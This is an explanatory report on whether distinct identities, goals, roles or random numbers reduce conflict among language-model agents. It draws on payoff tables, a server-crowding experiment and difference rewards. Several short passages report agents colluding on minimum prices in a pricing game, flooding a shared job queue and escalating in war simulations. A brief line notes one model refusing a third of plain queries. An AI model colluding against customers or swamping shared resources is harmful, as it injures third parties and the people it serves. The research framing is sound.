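# Whether distinct identities and goals reduce conflict between AI agents

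## What can be made distinct, and what counts as conflict

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set for it. Most agents now run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. When several agents work in the same code repository, sell in the same market or use the same computers, they form a multi-agent system, and they can get in each other's way. Whoever builds such a system can leave the agents alike or give them different names, jobs, goals or information. The question is which of these differences reduce conflict between agents and which cause it.

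Two coding agents in one repository can conflict even when their tasks are compatible. Suppose one developer asks an agent to make a sorting function ignore case, and another developer, unaware of this request, asks a second agent to let the same function sort in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line. Each version works alone, but the two fail when combined. A programmer who saw both requests could satisfy them with one short edit. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 85 pairs of tasks that collide in this way and checked that each pair has a joint solution. With Claude Opus 4.8, a single agent that received both requests satisfied both in 62% of cases. Two agents that each received one request and did not know of each other did so in 16%. Telling an agent that a peer existed made no significant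 difference, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss.

Those figures don't isolate the effect of separate identities, because the comparison changes several things at once. The two agents ran on the same model, but they served different developers, had different goals and saw different instructions, and the single agent knew more than either of them. Any of those differences could have caused the worse results.

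### What a designer can vary

At least seven things can differ between two agents, and a designer can often change one while leaving the rest alone.

| What differs | An example in the shared repository |
|---|---|
| Private input | One agent's prompt contains the number 1, the other's the number 2 |
| Goal or reward | One agent scores points for fast code, the other for readable code |
| Role | One agent writes code, the other reviews it |
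| Principal | The agents work for different developers |
| Identity label | One agent signs its messages "Red", the other "Blue" |
| Self-model | One agent takes its peer for a copy of itself, the other takes its peer for a stranger |
| Underlying model | One agent runs on Claude, the other on GPT |

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Two principals may want the same thing, so agents with different principals do not always have different goals. A role is one agent's share of the work. Some systems enforce roles, for instance by denying the reviewer permission to edit files, while others only mention them in the prompt. A persona describes an agent's character, motives or social position. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) includes both roles and personas in an agent's "profile", which can range from a simple role description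 to an elaborate character. An identity label is a name or tag that marks an agent as an individual or as a member of a group without changing its goal.

These differences are easy to confuse because most of them reach a language model in the same form, as text. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), only three things distinguish one agent from another: its context (the text in front of it), its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to tools and memory) and the underlying model. A goal, a role, a name and a meaningless number can all be sentences in a prompt, but they have different effects. In the server experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), a number with no instruction attached was enough to spread some agents' requests across two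 servers.

Research on agents that learn by trial and reward offers a stricter list. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count five ways in which two such agents can differ:

- what they observe
- how the environment changes them
- how their actions change the environment
- what earns them reward
- how they choose an action from what they observe (their "policy")

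Private inputs, goals and underlying models fit this list easily. A role fits if it comes with enforced permissions, because an agent that can merge code affects the repository differently from one that cannot. Names and self-models are not separate items on the list. In these terms, a name is another observation, and it matters only if some agent's policy depends on it.

In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) prove that agents that share a goal, in the form of a common reward, can still be of different types. They count two agents as the same type if swapping them, and relabelling their actions and observations to match, leaves the value of every possible policy unchanged. Agents that share a single policy can also behave differently if they have different inputs or roles, as Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) point out in *When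 Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*

"Distinct identity" covers several separate interventions, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, two cases of "distinct agents" going badly have almost nothing else in common. In Anthropic's three-way turf war, copies of one model worked on incompatible goals. In the experiments of *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), visible labels naming each agent's model family were enough to produce factions.

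### Kinds of failure

The most useful scheme for classifying conflict between agents comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate, and by whether the agents' objectives are identical, overlapping or opposed.

Miscoordination is a bad joint outcome among agents whose goals are compatible. Hammond and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for agents with the same goal or nearly the same goal. They warn that wanting the same prize is not enough. The agents' goals conflict if only one of them can win it, and are the same if they win or lose as a team. The sorting example falls just outside this strict definition because each agent cares only about its own request, although the two requests are compatible.

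Miscoordination is common even when agents know about each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 coding tasks. Each agent had to add one of two compatible features, and the two could message each other at any time. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent building both features. The messages reduced crude clashes between edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered, sent warnings too late to matter and broke promises about who would edit what. Those models are now more than a year old, but the results with Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that the gap persists in newer models.

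A conflict of interest is a situation in which one agent can reach its goal only at another's expense. It need not end badly. If two agents each want the last seat on a flight and one gets it, someone is disappointed, but nothing is wasted. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for an outcome in which agents with partly different goals end up off the Pareto frontier, meaning at least one could have done better without making another worse off. Two booking agents reach such an outcome if they bombard the airline's website until it crashes.

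Conflict can arise through escalation, in which each agent answers the other's last move with a stronger one. Hammond and colleagues treat escalation as a form of conflict rather than a separate category. They cite a simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight nation-states. All five models showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. They also cite a benchmark in which agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. When one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more, and even the most advanced models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.

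Collusion is cooperation that harms a third party, such as customers or the agents' own principals. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that had identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by round three. Agents without one matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. There was little friction between the agents in either case, so anyone who wants to reduce conflict between agents also has to check whether their cooperation harms others.

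### Three payoff tables

Game theory is the mathematics of choices that affect one another, and small games from it can show where a difference between agents could help. In each table below, two agents choose at the same time. The first number in a cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice.

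Two agents are in a coordination game when one writes a function that looks up data and the other writes the code that calls it. They have to agree on whether the function returns a list or a dictionary, two common ways of storing data. Mediratta and colleagues use a mismatch between the two as an example of edits that merge cleanly but don't work together.

| | Agent 2: list | Agent 2: dictionary |
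|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: list** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: dictionary** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents choose "list", an agent that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same holds if both choose "dictionary". The two equilibria have equal payoffs, so the agents' only problem is to choose the same one. Similarity helps here, because two copies of one model with a strong habit of returning lists will both choose "list" without communicating.

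Now suppose each agent needs a test machine. There are two machines, and each can run one job tonight. If both agents pick the same machine, both jobs fail.

| | Agent 2: machine A | Agent 2: machine B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: machine A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1: machine B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the two equilibria where neither agent randomizes, the agents choose different machines. Identical agents have trouble reaching these equilibria because, as Ezaki and colleagues note, agents with the same input respond with the same probabilities. If each picks machine A with probability *p*, independently of the other, they end up on different machines with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half, reached when *p* is one half. If both always pick machine A, they collide every time.

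Giving agents some difference that lets them act differently is called symmetry breaking. If one agent's prompt contains a 1 and the other's contains a 2, and both follow the rule "the lower number takes machine A", the success rate rises from at most one half to 100%. Both agents must use the same rule, because if agent 2 assumes that the lower number takes machine B, both agents will go to machine A.

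Agents can sometimes become distinct without a designer making them so. If the agents can see that they collided and toss a fair coin again, the chance that they are still stuck halves with each attempt, to one in eight after three. But randomising takes time. In *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026) study identical users who must settle on distinct numbers through a shared channel. They prove a lower limit on the error of every protocol that treats the users alike, including protocols that adapt and randomise. Agents can also become distinct through experience. When Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and an identical prompt to look for software vulnerabilities, the agents came to specialise in particular types of search.

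A small change to the payoffs creates a conflict of interest. If machine A is faster and is worth 2 while machine B is worth 1, both agents still prefer either split to a collision, but each would rather use machine A. A label can still settle which agent uses which machine, but it now also settles which agent gets the higher payoff.

Amir and colleagues ask the same question about whole teams, namely how much higher a team can score if its members may act differently than if they must all act alike. Take two agents and two tasks, where each agent has one unit of effort to spend and the team's score is the score of its weaker task. If a task's score is the largest effort that any single agent puts into it, agents that act alike do best by splitting their effort evenly, which gives the team 0.5, while two specialists score 1. If a task's score is instead the average effort across agents, both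 arrangements score 0.5. Their theorems show that, broadly, letting agents differ raises the team's score when the scoring of each task favours concentrated effort, and cannot raise it when the scoring favours effort spread evenly over the agents.

The third table is a prisoner's dilemma in which two agents send jobs to one queue. Each can wait its turn or flood the queue with requests.

| | Agent 2: wait | Agent 2: flood |
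|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: wait** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1: flood** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 gets 5 by flooding and 3 by waiting. If agent 2 floods, agent 1 gets 1 by flooding and 0 by waiting. Flooding is better in both cases, and the same is true for agent 2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to flood and get 1 each, although both would prefer to wait and get 3 each. Something roughly similar happened when Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents set up programs that asked for service 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs.

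Calling these two agents Red and Blue doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Neither does running them on different models or giving them different life stories, as long as each still wants its own payoff and acts on it. Changing the game would help. An enforced role could remove the option to flood. Or the designer could make the agents' goals less distinct by giving each agent the sum of both payoffs. Waiting then earns 6 against an agent that waits and 5 against one that floods, while flooding earns 5 and 2 respectively, so waiting is always better.

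Being alike might even help agents in this game. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a close copy of itself can expect the copy to choose as it does, so it only has to compare the outcomes where both get 3 and where both get 1. It is unclear whether real agents reason this way. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran with communication allowed, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once.

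### The arguments on each side

One argument for making agents distinct is that they can divide the work. A team of specialists can cover tasks that generalists would each leave half-finished, and agents that differ are less likely to try to do the same thing at the same time. Anthropic saw 18 of 30 agents running on the same model create a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop", after they had all started together. In CooperBench, the pairs that succeeded had often split the roles or files between them, though few pairs did this. The other argument is about accountability, whose diffusion Hammond and colleagues list among the ethical problems of multi-agent systems. If an agent has a lasting name and a known share of the work, people know where to start looking when something breaks.

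The argument against making agents distinct is that differences can divide them into opposing sides. An agent with its own goal or its own principal acquires interests that can clash with those of other agents, which may turn a team's coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Labels can make agents favour their own group, although *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) attributes much of the apparent effect to tasks in which agents lose nothing by doing so. Specialisation can also destroy shared conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Both rules are sensible, and both copies had the goal of letting the ambulance through. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of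 40 for the untrained models.

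## Nine agents and two servers

The server experiment published by Ezaki and colleagues in November 2026 is the cleanest test of whether a small difference between agents helps. The agents in a group ran on the same model, had the same instructions and could not talk to each other. In the key comparison, the researchers varied only a number in the prompt.

Each simulated group began with 16 agents. Every agent had one job to get processed before a deadline, and in each round it could send the job to server A, send it to server B or wait. Server A was down at first and then recovered, but the shared status report was two rounds old and still listed A as unavailable. The researchers scripted the early rounds so that every group reached the same point, with seven jobs done, nine left and one round to go. The nine remaining agents then saw a record showing that A had just processed a request,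 and chose for themselves what to do. In that round, A could take six jobs and B could take two. If more agents chose a server than it could take, a lottery picked which jobs it would run, and the others missed the deadline.

### Six jobs, 7.40 or eight

If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

C(*m*, *b*) = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

because a server completes either all the requests it gets or as many as it has room for, whichever is smaller. If all nine agents choose A, they complete 6 + 0 = 6 jobs and B sits idle. If seven choose A and two choose B, they complete 6 + 2 = 8, the most that the servers can handle.

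Without some way to coordinate, the best the agents can do is randomise. Suppose each one chooses A with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is too high, B often sits idle, and if it is too low, B gets requests that A could have taken. The best value is about 0.74, which gives the following chances:

| Agents at A | Agents at B | Jobs completed | Chance if *p* is 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
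| 9 | 0 | 6 | 7% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 21% |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 30% |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 24% |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 13% |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4% |
| 3 or fewer | 6 or more | 5 or fewer | 1% |

The average number of jobs, weighted by probability, is about 7.40. The agents find a perfect split only a little more than half the time.

Crowding onto A is also bad for the agents individually. With all nine there, each has a 6 in 9 chance of success, but an agent that switched to B alone would be certain to succeed, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. If the agents randomised selfishly, each would choose A 81% of the time in equilibrium, and they would complete an average of 7.29 jobs. This assumes the agents know that nine of them remain, but the prompts did not include this information.

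### Why identical prompts give identical odds

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word) based on its prompt, then randomly picks one according to those probabilities. Two copies given the same prompt can therefore give different answers, but they are equally likely to pick B.

Ezaki and colleagues checked how much of the lost work this explains. They confirmed that all agents in a group had read identical prompts, then measured how often agents in each condition chose each server. From those rates, they predicted how many jobs a group would complete if each agent chose independently. In the conditions where choices varied, the predictions missed the observed averages by only 0.056 jobs on average.

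Giving every agent the same odds of choosing A would be tolerable if those odds were near 74%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna came close once, when a shorter version of the status report led it to send 80 of 108 requests to A and complete 7.33 jobs per group. Usually the odds were far more lopsided. In a comparison of five models, four sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A once they had seen that it worked. Telling the agents that nine of them were competing did not fix this. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time, and Luna crowded less with one version of the report but more with the other.

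### One number or nine

The researchers then ran the final round with three versions of the prompt. One had no extra number, one had a random number shared by all nine agents in a group, and one had a different random number for each agent. The number appeared under the name "private_draw", with no instructions for using it. Each model played 24 groups with each version.

| Average jobs completed | No number | One common number | Different numbers |
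|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The comparison between the last two columns is well controlled because both conditions used the same prompts, with nine agents seeing each of 24 numbers, and only the grouping changed. Sol sent 160 of its 216 requests to A when agents in a group shared a number, and 158 when they had different numbers. Yet nine of its 24 groups completed all eight jobs when their numbers differed, and none did when they shared one.

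Sol did worse with a common number than with no number, because whole groups reacted to it together. In 17 groups, every agent chose A, as they did without a number. In the other seven, most agents chose B, and those groups completed only two to four jobs.

A separate run suggests how Sol used the number. Agents with numbers below 0.7 never chose B, while 44 of the 66 agents with higher numbers did. Nobody had told them to do this. Gemini started with a different problem, since without a number it leaned towards the smaller server. Adding any number shifted it towards A, so the rise from 5.50 to 7.25 is the fair measure of how much *different* numbers helped Gemini.

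Haiku ignored the numbers completely, and Luna chose B only four times in 216 decisions. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5 with different numbers but not with a common one, and it refused to answer a third of the time when it was given a number. A difference in the prompt only helps if the model acts on it, and for now you have to test each model to find out whether it does.

### Rules, and when crowding costs nothing

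Explicit rules helped Haiku. In one test, agents whose number was below 0.22 had to choose B and the others could decide for themselves. Haiku's average rose from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the agents who were free to choose also went to B. In a later run that also told agents how many rivals they had, the same rule helped Luna slightly. When the rule also sent everyone else to A, Sol and Haiku followed it perfectly and averaged 7.46 jobs.

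Even agents that followed the rule perfectly fell short of eight, because the number who draw below 0.22 varies from group to group. With fresh random numbers, the complete rule would average about 7.37, which is no better than the best independent mixing. The agents would do better if they could see each other's numbers, because the two with the highest numbers could then go to B.

In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) built a ranking of this kind into agents that learn by trial and reward. At every step, each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, and the agents' ranks determine which peers they attend to. In a game with the same payoffs as the two test machines, these agents learned to choose different actions from each other every time, while agents with a shared deterministic policy succeeded about half the time. Agents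 given ordinary random noise instead of the ranking won none of their simulated battles.

Sometimes there is no problem to solve. Let *n* be the number of waiting jobs, *a* and *b* the capacities of the two servers, and *h* the number of rounds left. If everyone keeps choosing A, the number of jobs lost through crowding is

min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*)

In the basic set-up this is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs waiting instead of nine, it is 6 − 6 = 0, because A can take them all. With a second round before the deadline, it is 9 − 9 = 0, because the agents that A rejects can try again. Agents that all do the same thing are a problem only when the resource they all want is too small for them. Ezaki and colleagues ran both variants, and Haiku and Luna lost no jobs in either.

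### Identifiers that fail to separate agents

Many systems already make agents different by giving each one an identifier. Whether this works depends on which part of the identifier the model uses. An earlier study, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), put agents in groups of four, where each had to decide whether to participate in a task. Each group aimed to get the share of participants as close as possible to one third, and its loss was the square of the difference between the actual share and one third. If each agent independently participated with probability one third, the average loss would be 0.056.

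When each agent had its own long random identifier, groups running on GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash did about that well. When all four agents saw the same identifier, they all made the same choice in about 90% of groups, and the loss rose to roughly 0.2, which is worse than the 0.111 loss if nobody ever participated. Both models behaved as if they read the identifier as a single number and participated if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. An instruction to make independent random choices weakened the effect, but most groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

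The third result is the most useful for designers. The researchers gave each agent a unique identifier in a common format that begins with the time of its creation. The four identifiers in a group differed only in their later digits, and every identifier created to date in this format falls in the lowest 1% of the range. Nearly every agent participated, and the loss rose to almost 0.4. The agents acted alike despite their distinct identifiers because the digits that differed barely affected the decision.

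A role name can fail in the same way. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect coloured balls without communicating. An agent got a ball only if the other did not pick it in the same step. Random sampling was switched off, so each agent always gave its most probable answer. Agents with identical prompts never finished the task. Neither did agents named "Leader" and "Follower", because the names did not specify which agent should take which balls. After each collision, both agents revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

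Yuan and colleagues then prompted the agents to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that matched their role. Across a wider set of such tasks, this approach succeeded in 99.6% of cases, compared with 71.1% when each agent tried to predict what the other would do. Being copies helped the agents here, because agents that reason alike tend to arrive at the same division.

### Whether the number worked as an identity

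The regrouping of the prompts rules out reading the server experiment as evidence that agents get along better when each has its own identity. No prompt revealed whether other agents had the same number. If a private number made an agent see itself as an individual, it would have done so equally in the common-number groups, where Sol did worse than with no number.

The number did not create separate interests either. Each agent pursued only its own client's job in all three conditions, and one of the nine jobs was bound to fail, so the agents always had a small conflict of interest over whose it would be. The numbers just helped settle which server each agent used, and therefore which agents had better odds. In a seven–two split, an agent at B is certain to succeed and an agent at A has a 6 in 7 chance. Designers who want to change agents' goals can use difference rewards, which score each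 agent by what its own action adds to the team's result.

In the participation study, however, Sol and Gemini relied on the identifier much less when the prompt presented it as a record's identifier rather than the agent's. A model may give more weight to an input presented as information about itself. But the identifier was still a random string, with no goal, persona or group attached.

The server experiment is therefore evidence for symmetry breaking, but not for giving agents different goals. It also covers only one simulated decision by agents that cannot talk to each other.

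### Copies that can talk

Agents also act alike when they have many options. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name, though they could have chosen any name. In a writers' workshop with no guidance on what to write about, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

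These are uncontrolled observations. Anthropic did not run the same tasks with agents it had made different, so nobody knows how much a unique number or role would have helped. The branch name problem looks easy to fix, since agents could add their own identifier to the name.

Acting alike worsened the flood of requests to the job queue, which accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. But flooding may also have benefited each agent whatever the others did, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and different numbers would not remove that incentive. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common protocols, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

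Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models. That seems right, but they may still read the same status page at the same moment, as the agents in the server experiment did. Agents can also conform by colluding, as they did in Anthropic's pricing game.

### Identifiers for agents that share one network

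Researchers met the same problem years earlier in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and reward. They often train one neural network for all the agents to share, so that each agent's experience improves all of them. But agents with the same observations then get the same policy.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave an example in which this problem gets much worse as agents are added. An even number of agents, *n*, each choose 0 or 1. The team scores 1 if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. If the agents share a policy and have nothing to tell them apart, their best option is for each to toss a fair coin. All 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations are then equally likely and only two of them score, so the team's expected score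 is 2/2<sup>*n*</sup> of the maximum. That is one half for two agents, as with the two test machines, and about 0.2% for ten.

The standard remedy, which dates from work in 2016 and 2017, is to add an identifier to each agent's observations. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this "agent indication" and prove that it is enough in principle. Because each agent's identifier is different, no two agents ever have the same input, so a single policy can do whatever the best separate policy for each agent would do.

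The proof shows that such a policy exists, which doesn't mean that training will find it. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, tested agents on two games, one that rewards them for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. With 16 agents, the average rewards were:

| | Actions must differ | Actions must match |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.07 |
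| Shared network, no identifier | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Shared network with identifier | 0.13 | 0.55 |

In the first game, adding the identifier doubled a very poor score, but the result was still far below what separate networks achieved. Tessera and colleagues trace this to conflicting updates. When two agents see similar things but need to act differently, a change to the network that improves one agent's behaviour tends to worsen the other's. In the first game, agents that saw only their identifier did better than agents that also saw their observations. To address this, the researchers use a second network that produces a separate set of weights for each agent from its identifier.

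*Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives two further reasons why identifiers are weak. The only parts of the network specific to an agent are its identifier input and that input's connections, and the network's input has to grow with every agent added. None of this explains why Haiku ignored its number, since conflicting updates arise only in training and the server experiment involved no training.

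In the second game, where all agents had to do the same thing, a shared network without identifiers got a perfect score, and adding identifiers cut that score almost in half. Language models show a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 games, reports that two copies of a model tend to do well when the best joint play is for both to choose the same action, but that their similarity is a disadvantage when they need to choose different actions.

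## Separate rewards designed to serve one team goal

The numbers in the server experiment helped agents act differently, but each agent still pursued its own client's job. A designer who trains the agents can also choose what each one is rewarded for. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) describes how to give each agent a separate reward so that pursuing it also raises the value of the team's work.

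### Two robots and two sites

Dividing the team's score among the agents, the obvious approach, can fail. Suppose two robots each choose one of two sites to explore. Site 1 is worth 10 to the team and site 2 is worth 4. A second visitor to either site adds nothing, so the team does best when the robots go to different sites.

| Where the robots go | Team value | Rewards if visitors split a site's value | Difference rewards |
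|---|---|---|---|
| Both to site 1 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| One to each site | 14 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Both to site 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

If robots at the same site split its value, both stay at site 1, because each gets 5 there and would get only 4 by moving to site 2. The team then gets 10 instead of the 14 it would get if they visited different sites. This happens even though the robots' rewards always add up to the team's value. A robot that moves from site 2 to join the other at site 1 raises its own reward from 4 to 5 but lowers the other's by 5, so the team loses 4.

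An agent's difference reward is the team's value minus what that value would have been if the agent had been absent or had taken some fixed default action:

*D*<sub>*i*</sub> = *G*(what everyone did) − *G*(the same, without agent *i*)

Here *G* is the team's value. When both robots are at site 1, each gets 10 − 10 = 0, because the other would have collected the 10 anyway. A robot that moves to site 2 gets 14 − 10 = 4, so one of them moves and the team gets 14. Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

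The proof that this works in general takes two lines. Suppose agent *i* changes its action from *old* to *new* while the others keep theirs. The value without agent *i* is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

*D*<sub>*i*</sub>(new) − *D*<sub>*i*</sub>(old) = [*G*(new) − *G*(without *i*)] − [*G*(old) − *G*(without *i*)]

= *G*(new) − *G*(old)

An action that raises the agent's difference reward therefore raises the team's value by the same amount.

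The rewards give one robot a reason to leave site 1 but don't determine which one. If both move at once, they meet at site 2 and each gets 0 again. Identical robots that randomise independently can average at most about 11.1, by choosing site 1 with probability 5/7, so they still need some way to break the symmetry.

### Why not just share the team's score?

Giving every agent the full team value also passes the two-line test and creates the same Nash equilibria as difference rewards, but agents can learn faster from difference rewards. In a large team, a shared reward changes mostly because of what the other agents do, so an agent struggles to tell whether its own choice helped. A difference reward removes much of that noise by subtracting the value the team would have without the agent.

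*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) measured the effect with a variant of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Every week, 168 agents each picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors was worth *x*·e<sup>−*x*/6</sup>, which peaks at about 2.2 when six agents attend and is close to zero when the bar is packed. Each agent estimated how rewarding each night was and updated its estimate after every visit.

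There are too many agents for every night to have only six visitors. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total value of about 13.24. In runs compared at week 2,000, agents with difference rewards found this arrangement and averaged 13.05. Agents that all received the team's value averaged 6.01, and agents that split their night's value equally with its other visitors averaged 3.25.

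Equal splitting failed because an agent on the packed night could always do better by moving to a less crowded one, so agents kept switching until every night was overcrowded. With difference rewards, an agent that becomes a night's seventh visitor lowers that night's value by about 0.03 and gets a negative reward, while an agent that stays on the packed night gets a reward close to zero.

Shared rewards eventually led to the best arrangement, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as difference rewards. When only one night counted towards the team's value, shared rewards took five times as long as difference rewards. Difference rewards also needed less information, since an agent only had to know the attendance on its own night, while a shared reward depended on the attendance on all seven.

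The result is very unequal, with 132 agents attending a worthless night every week. That hardly matters if the agents are parts of one machine, but it would matter if each represented a different customer.

Wolpert and Tumer also applied the idea to computer networks, where routers often send packets along the path that is fastest for those packets, ignoring the delays this causes to other traffic. This can produce Braess' paradox, in which a new link slows everyone down. In their road version, six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a travel time of 83 units. A new short cut would reduce a lone driver's time from 61 to 31, but when all six drivers choose selfishly, each takes 92.

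In a simulated network of the same shape with four units of traffic, the extra link raised the average cost per packet from 72.00 to 87.37 under selfish routing, but only from 72.25 to 73.41 with approximate difference rewards. However, the researchers had the learning routers make about half of their choices with a version of the algorithm that knew the load on every router. Without it, the learning routers did about as well as selfish routers in this network and worse in a larger one. The experiment therefore supports the reward more strongly than it supports the routers' ability to learn from it.

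### Working out what would have happened

A difference reward requires estimating an outcome that did not happen. In the bar problem this was easy because the designers knew the formula for a night's value. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek (2020) compute the difference directly when they know the reward function, and otherwise train a network to predict the reward. Physical robots have to approximate other robots' losses. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) warns that such approximations can be brittle. When the researchers replaced the difference reward with a selfish one, one learning algorithm performed dramatically worse but another did not, and they could not explain why.

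The problem is severe for teams of language models because they often get a single score at the end of a long task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the example of Kimi's Agent Swarm, whose runs reach 1,500 coordinated steps. One final score provides little information about which of those steps helped.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tried difference rewards on pairs of models solving maths problems. A "Thinker" wrote reasoning that a "Solver" used to write the answer. The Thinker's reward was based on the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. A Thinker that contributes nothing therefore gets no reward, whereas under a shared reward it gets credit for the Solver's work. The Solver needed a different reward because without the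 Solver there would be no answer to score.

In the main comparison, this method beat a shared reward on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, for all four models tested, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. The method used extra computation to score the Solver's solo answers, so the comparison slightly favours it.

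Removing an agent may be the wrong comparison for a language model, because without the Thinker's message, the Solver receives a prompt it would not normally get. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting score measures the value of the agent's presence rather than of what it wrote. The paper's method, C3, returns to the point just before a message, samples several alternative messages from the same agent, and runs the rest of the team to the end from each one. It then compares each message's average score with the average for the alternatives.

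With four runs per message, C3's rankings of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 runs per message, close to the 0.73 between two such references. Rankings from a trained model that predicted each message's value had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference. A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than one trained with the stronger of two existing methods.

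A run can be replayed only if the system records everything that affects what happens next. A team that passes text between its members can meet this condition. But if an agent has changed something outside the recorded system, such as a live website, it may not be able to return to the moment before the change.

Wolpert and Tumer avoid replays by deleting an agent's actions from the record and recalculating the team's value, without working out how the other agents would have reacted. This takes little computation, but the two-line proof still holds only if the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's choice, which may fail when agents influence each other. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, study a case where "follower" agents copy "leaders", so an action that benefits a leader can harm the team once others copy it. While the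 system is running, their solution changes which agents share a reward.

### Stuck at a poor equilibrium

The proof considers one agent changing its action at a time, but some improvements require several agents to change together. For example, the robots' world could have a third site, worth 20 but only if both robots visit it. When one robot is at site 1 and the other is at site 2, the team gets 14. If either robot went to site 3 alone, its difference reward would fall to 0, from 10 for the robot at site 1 or from 4 for the robot at site 2. So neither robot has a reason to move, although the team would get 20 if both went.

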